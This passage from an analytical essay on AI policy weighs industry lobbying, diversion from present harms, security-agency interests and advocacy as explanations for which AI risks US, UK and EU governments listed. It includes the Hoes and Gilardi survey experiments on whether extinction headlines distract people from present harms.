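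The first motive poorly explains the rules that followed. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 and in the EU's rules on general-purpose models fall on the largest developers or the most powerful models, so they don't apply to most smaller rivals. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and the lobby group TechNet opposed the Californian bill as drafted. Andreessen Horowitz also had its own interest, since it invests in start-ups that might have to follow the rules.

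The diversion explanation fits some of the evidence better. Company heads were present when Downing Street first spoke of existential threats, and the 2023 summit focused on models that did not yet exist. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* objected that well-resourced organisations, often linked to technology companies, were already promoting concern about catastrophic risk, so Britain was giving more attention to people who already had plenty. But governments also continued to address present harms. Order 14110 had separate sections on workers and civil rights, and the AI Act regulates hiring software as well as frontier models.

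The industry's interests also varied by country. France and Germany had young companies to protect and opposed binding rules on foundation models, so in Europe commercial interest was a reason to keep the list short. A company can also profit from a true warning, so showing that it had a motive does not settle whether the danger is real.

### A fit with security agencies

A risk that already belongs to a government office is easier to list. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how American officials, scientists and journalists came to treat AI as a security issue. They coded 25 texts and found that the language varied with the body responsible:

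| Share of coded passages | National Security Commission on AI | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's text, which the researchers date to 2019, mentions China 696 times. Defence bodies tended to describe enemies who required an urgent response, while the White House under Biden wrote more about risks to manage. The president's politics might matter as much as the institution, but the researchers had too few documents to tell.

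Another of their counts suggests a limit to this explanation. Passages coded "catastrophic" overlapped with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization". Writers who discussed military rivalry and writers who feared a catastrophe seem to have had largely separate discussions. A security agency has obvious reasons to adopt AI-assisted weapons as a category, because someone has to use the weapon, but loss of control can happen without an enemy and so doesn't fit naturally into such an agency's work.

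The 2025 removals fit that pattern, since misinformation and climate change were dropped while CBRN weapons and cyberattacks stayed. Fortune (2026) describes a wider shift in Washington towards seeing frontier AI in terms of cyberwarfare, infrastructure and rivalry between states. In June 2026, Trump gave the National Security Agency a deciding role in which models the government would examine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the Commerce Department, intelligence officials and pro-industry aides had earlier fought over who should test models, which suggests that agencies wanted responsibility for these risks.

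The existence of security agencies is not enough to explain why the list widened. The Defense Department and the CIA sat on the subcommittee behind the 2016 report, which had no category for CBRN weapons. The EU has no comparable security service of its own, yet its Code of Practice covers weapons and cyberattacks, so governments evidently copy categories from each other. Listing a risk also did not protect the staff who worked on it. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that cuts early in Trump's second term depleted that expertise. By August 2026, the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again.

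### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many of the critics already mentioned also worry that discussing human extinction takes time away from people whom AI is harming now. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial at length and defends discussion of existential risk against it. The critics' argument depends on attention and legislative time being scarce. If a newspaper has one front page and a government has room for one AI bill, an imagined disaster can take the place of a biased benefits system in both.

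*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this reasoning into steps. A critic has to show that some effect occurred (such as greater hype or more prominence for technology executives), that talk of extinction caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. The second step often fails. For example, investment in AI soared in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than the letters do. According to the paper, talk of existential risk could distract people if it was very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Britain's 2023 discussion paper doesn't meet that description, because it covered bias and jobs as well as loss of control.

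Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the criticism directly, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants:

- **Study 1:** 3,000 Americans, in February 2024
- **Study 2:** 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, in May 2024
- **Study 3:** 4,800 Americans, in June 2024

The researchers showed some participants five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

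The extinction headlines had an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
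| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance.

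Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically reliable. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3, so it may have been chance. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and each person rated more statements. The experiments are good evidence against a large, general distraction effect, but they can't rule out a small one or one confined to Britain.

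### From survey respondents to officials

A survey participant can rate every danger as serious, but a minister has to choose among them because money, staff and time are limited. Each participant also saw only a handful of headlines, whereas a minister may spend months in meetings with people who hold one view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not settle how institutions set their agendas and divide up money and expertise. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

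The better evidence on officials comes from how they spent money and time. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute about £400 million to the end of the decade, and the Lords committee's examples of broader government work included a £400,000 challenge fund for fairness. The thousandfold difference overstates the imbalance, because the larger sum covers several years, pays for expensive computing and could include work on bias, and because equality and data protection regulators have their own budgets. The summit is a clearer case of narrowing. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the government deliberately limited it to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. That left most existing uses of AI off the agenda.

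American policy is evidence against the distraction explanation. Biden's officials expanded the sections on discrimination and on dangerous models in the same executive order. The largest removal of present harms from the American list came in 2025, under an administration whose AI adviser ridiculed fears of doom. Such fears may have drawn attention away from some British programmes in 2023, but they can't explain why the US removed misinformation and climate change from its list.

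### Which explanations can be true together

The five explanations can all be partly right. Advocates could have supplied the language about loss of control years before ChatGPT gave ministers a reason to use it. Security agencies could then have set up a permanent office to deal with weapons and cyberattacks, and later test results could have persuaded a hostile administration to keep those risks on the list. Companies could have influenced the thresholds and penalties without putting the idea on the agenda.

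The causes probably varied by category. AI capability and the interests of security agencies best explain why AI-assisted cyberattack stayed on the list after a change of president. Neither explains the sentence about general AI that the British government published in 2021, which most likely came from specialist advocates. Public alarm in 2023 cannot have caused documents written in 2021. Nor can a network of donors be the only reason some categories survived, because the network's opponents kept them.

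Most of the documents that would settle more of this are internal. Successive drafts of Order 14110, with the agencies' comments, would show who proposed the three dangerous abilities and whether the biological threshold appeared before or after Casagrande's visit. Emails about the 2021 strategy might show who wrote the sentence on general AI and who tried to remove it. Memos by Horizon fellows would show whether the fellows raised extinction with their senators or only answered questions about it.

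Interviews would also help, especially with officials who worked on both the 2016 report and the later orders. Researchers would need to check their accounts against documents from the time, because officials who now believe AI is dangerous may remember believing it earlier than they did, and advisers may remember being more persuasive than they were.
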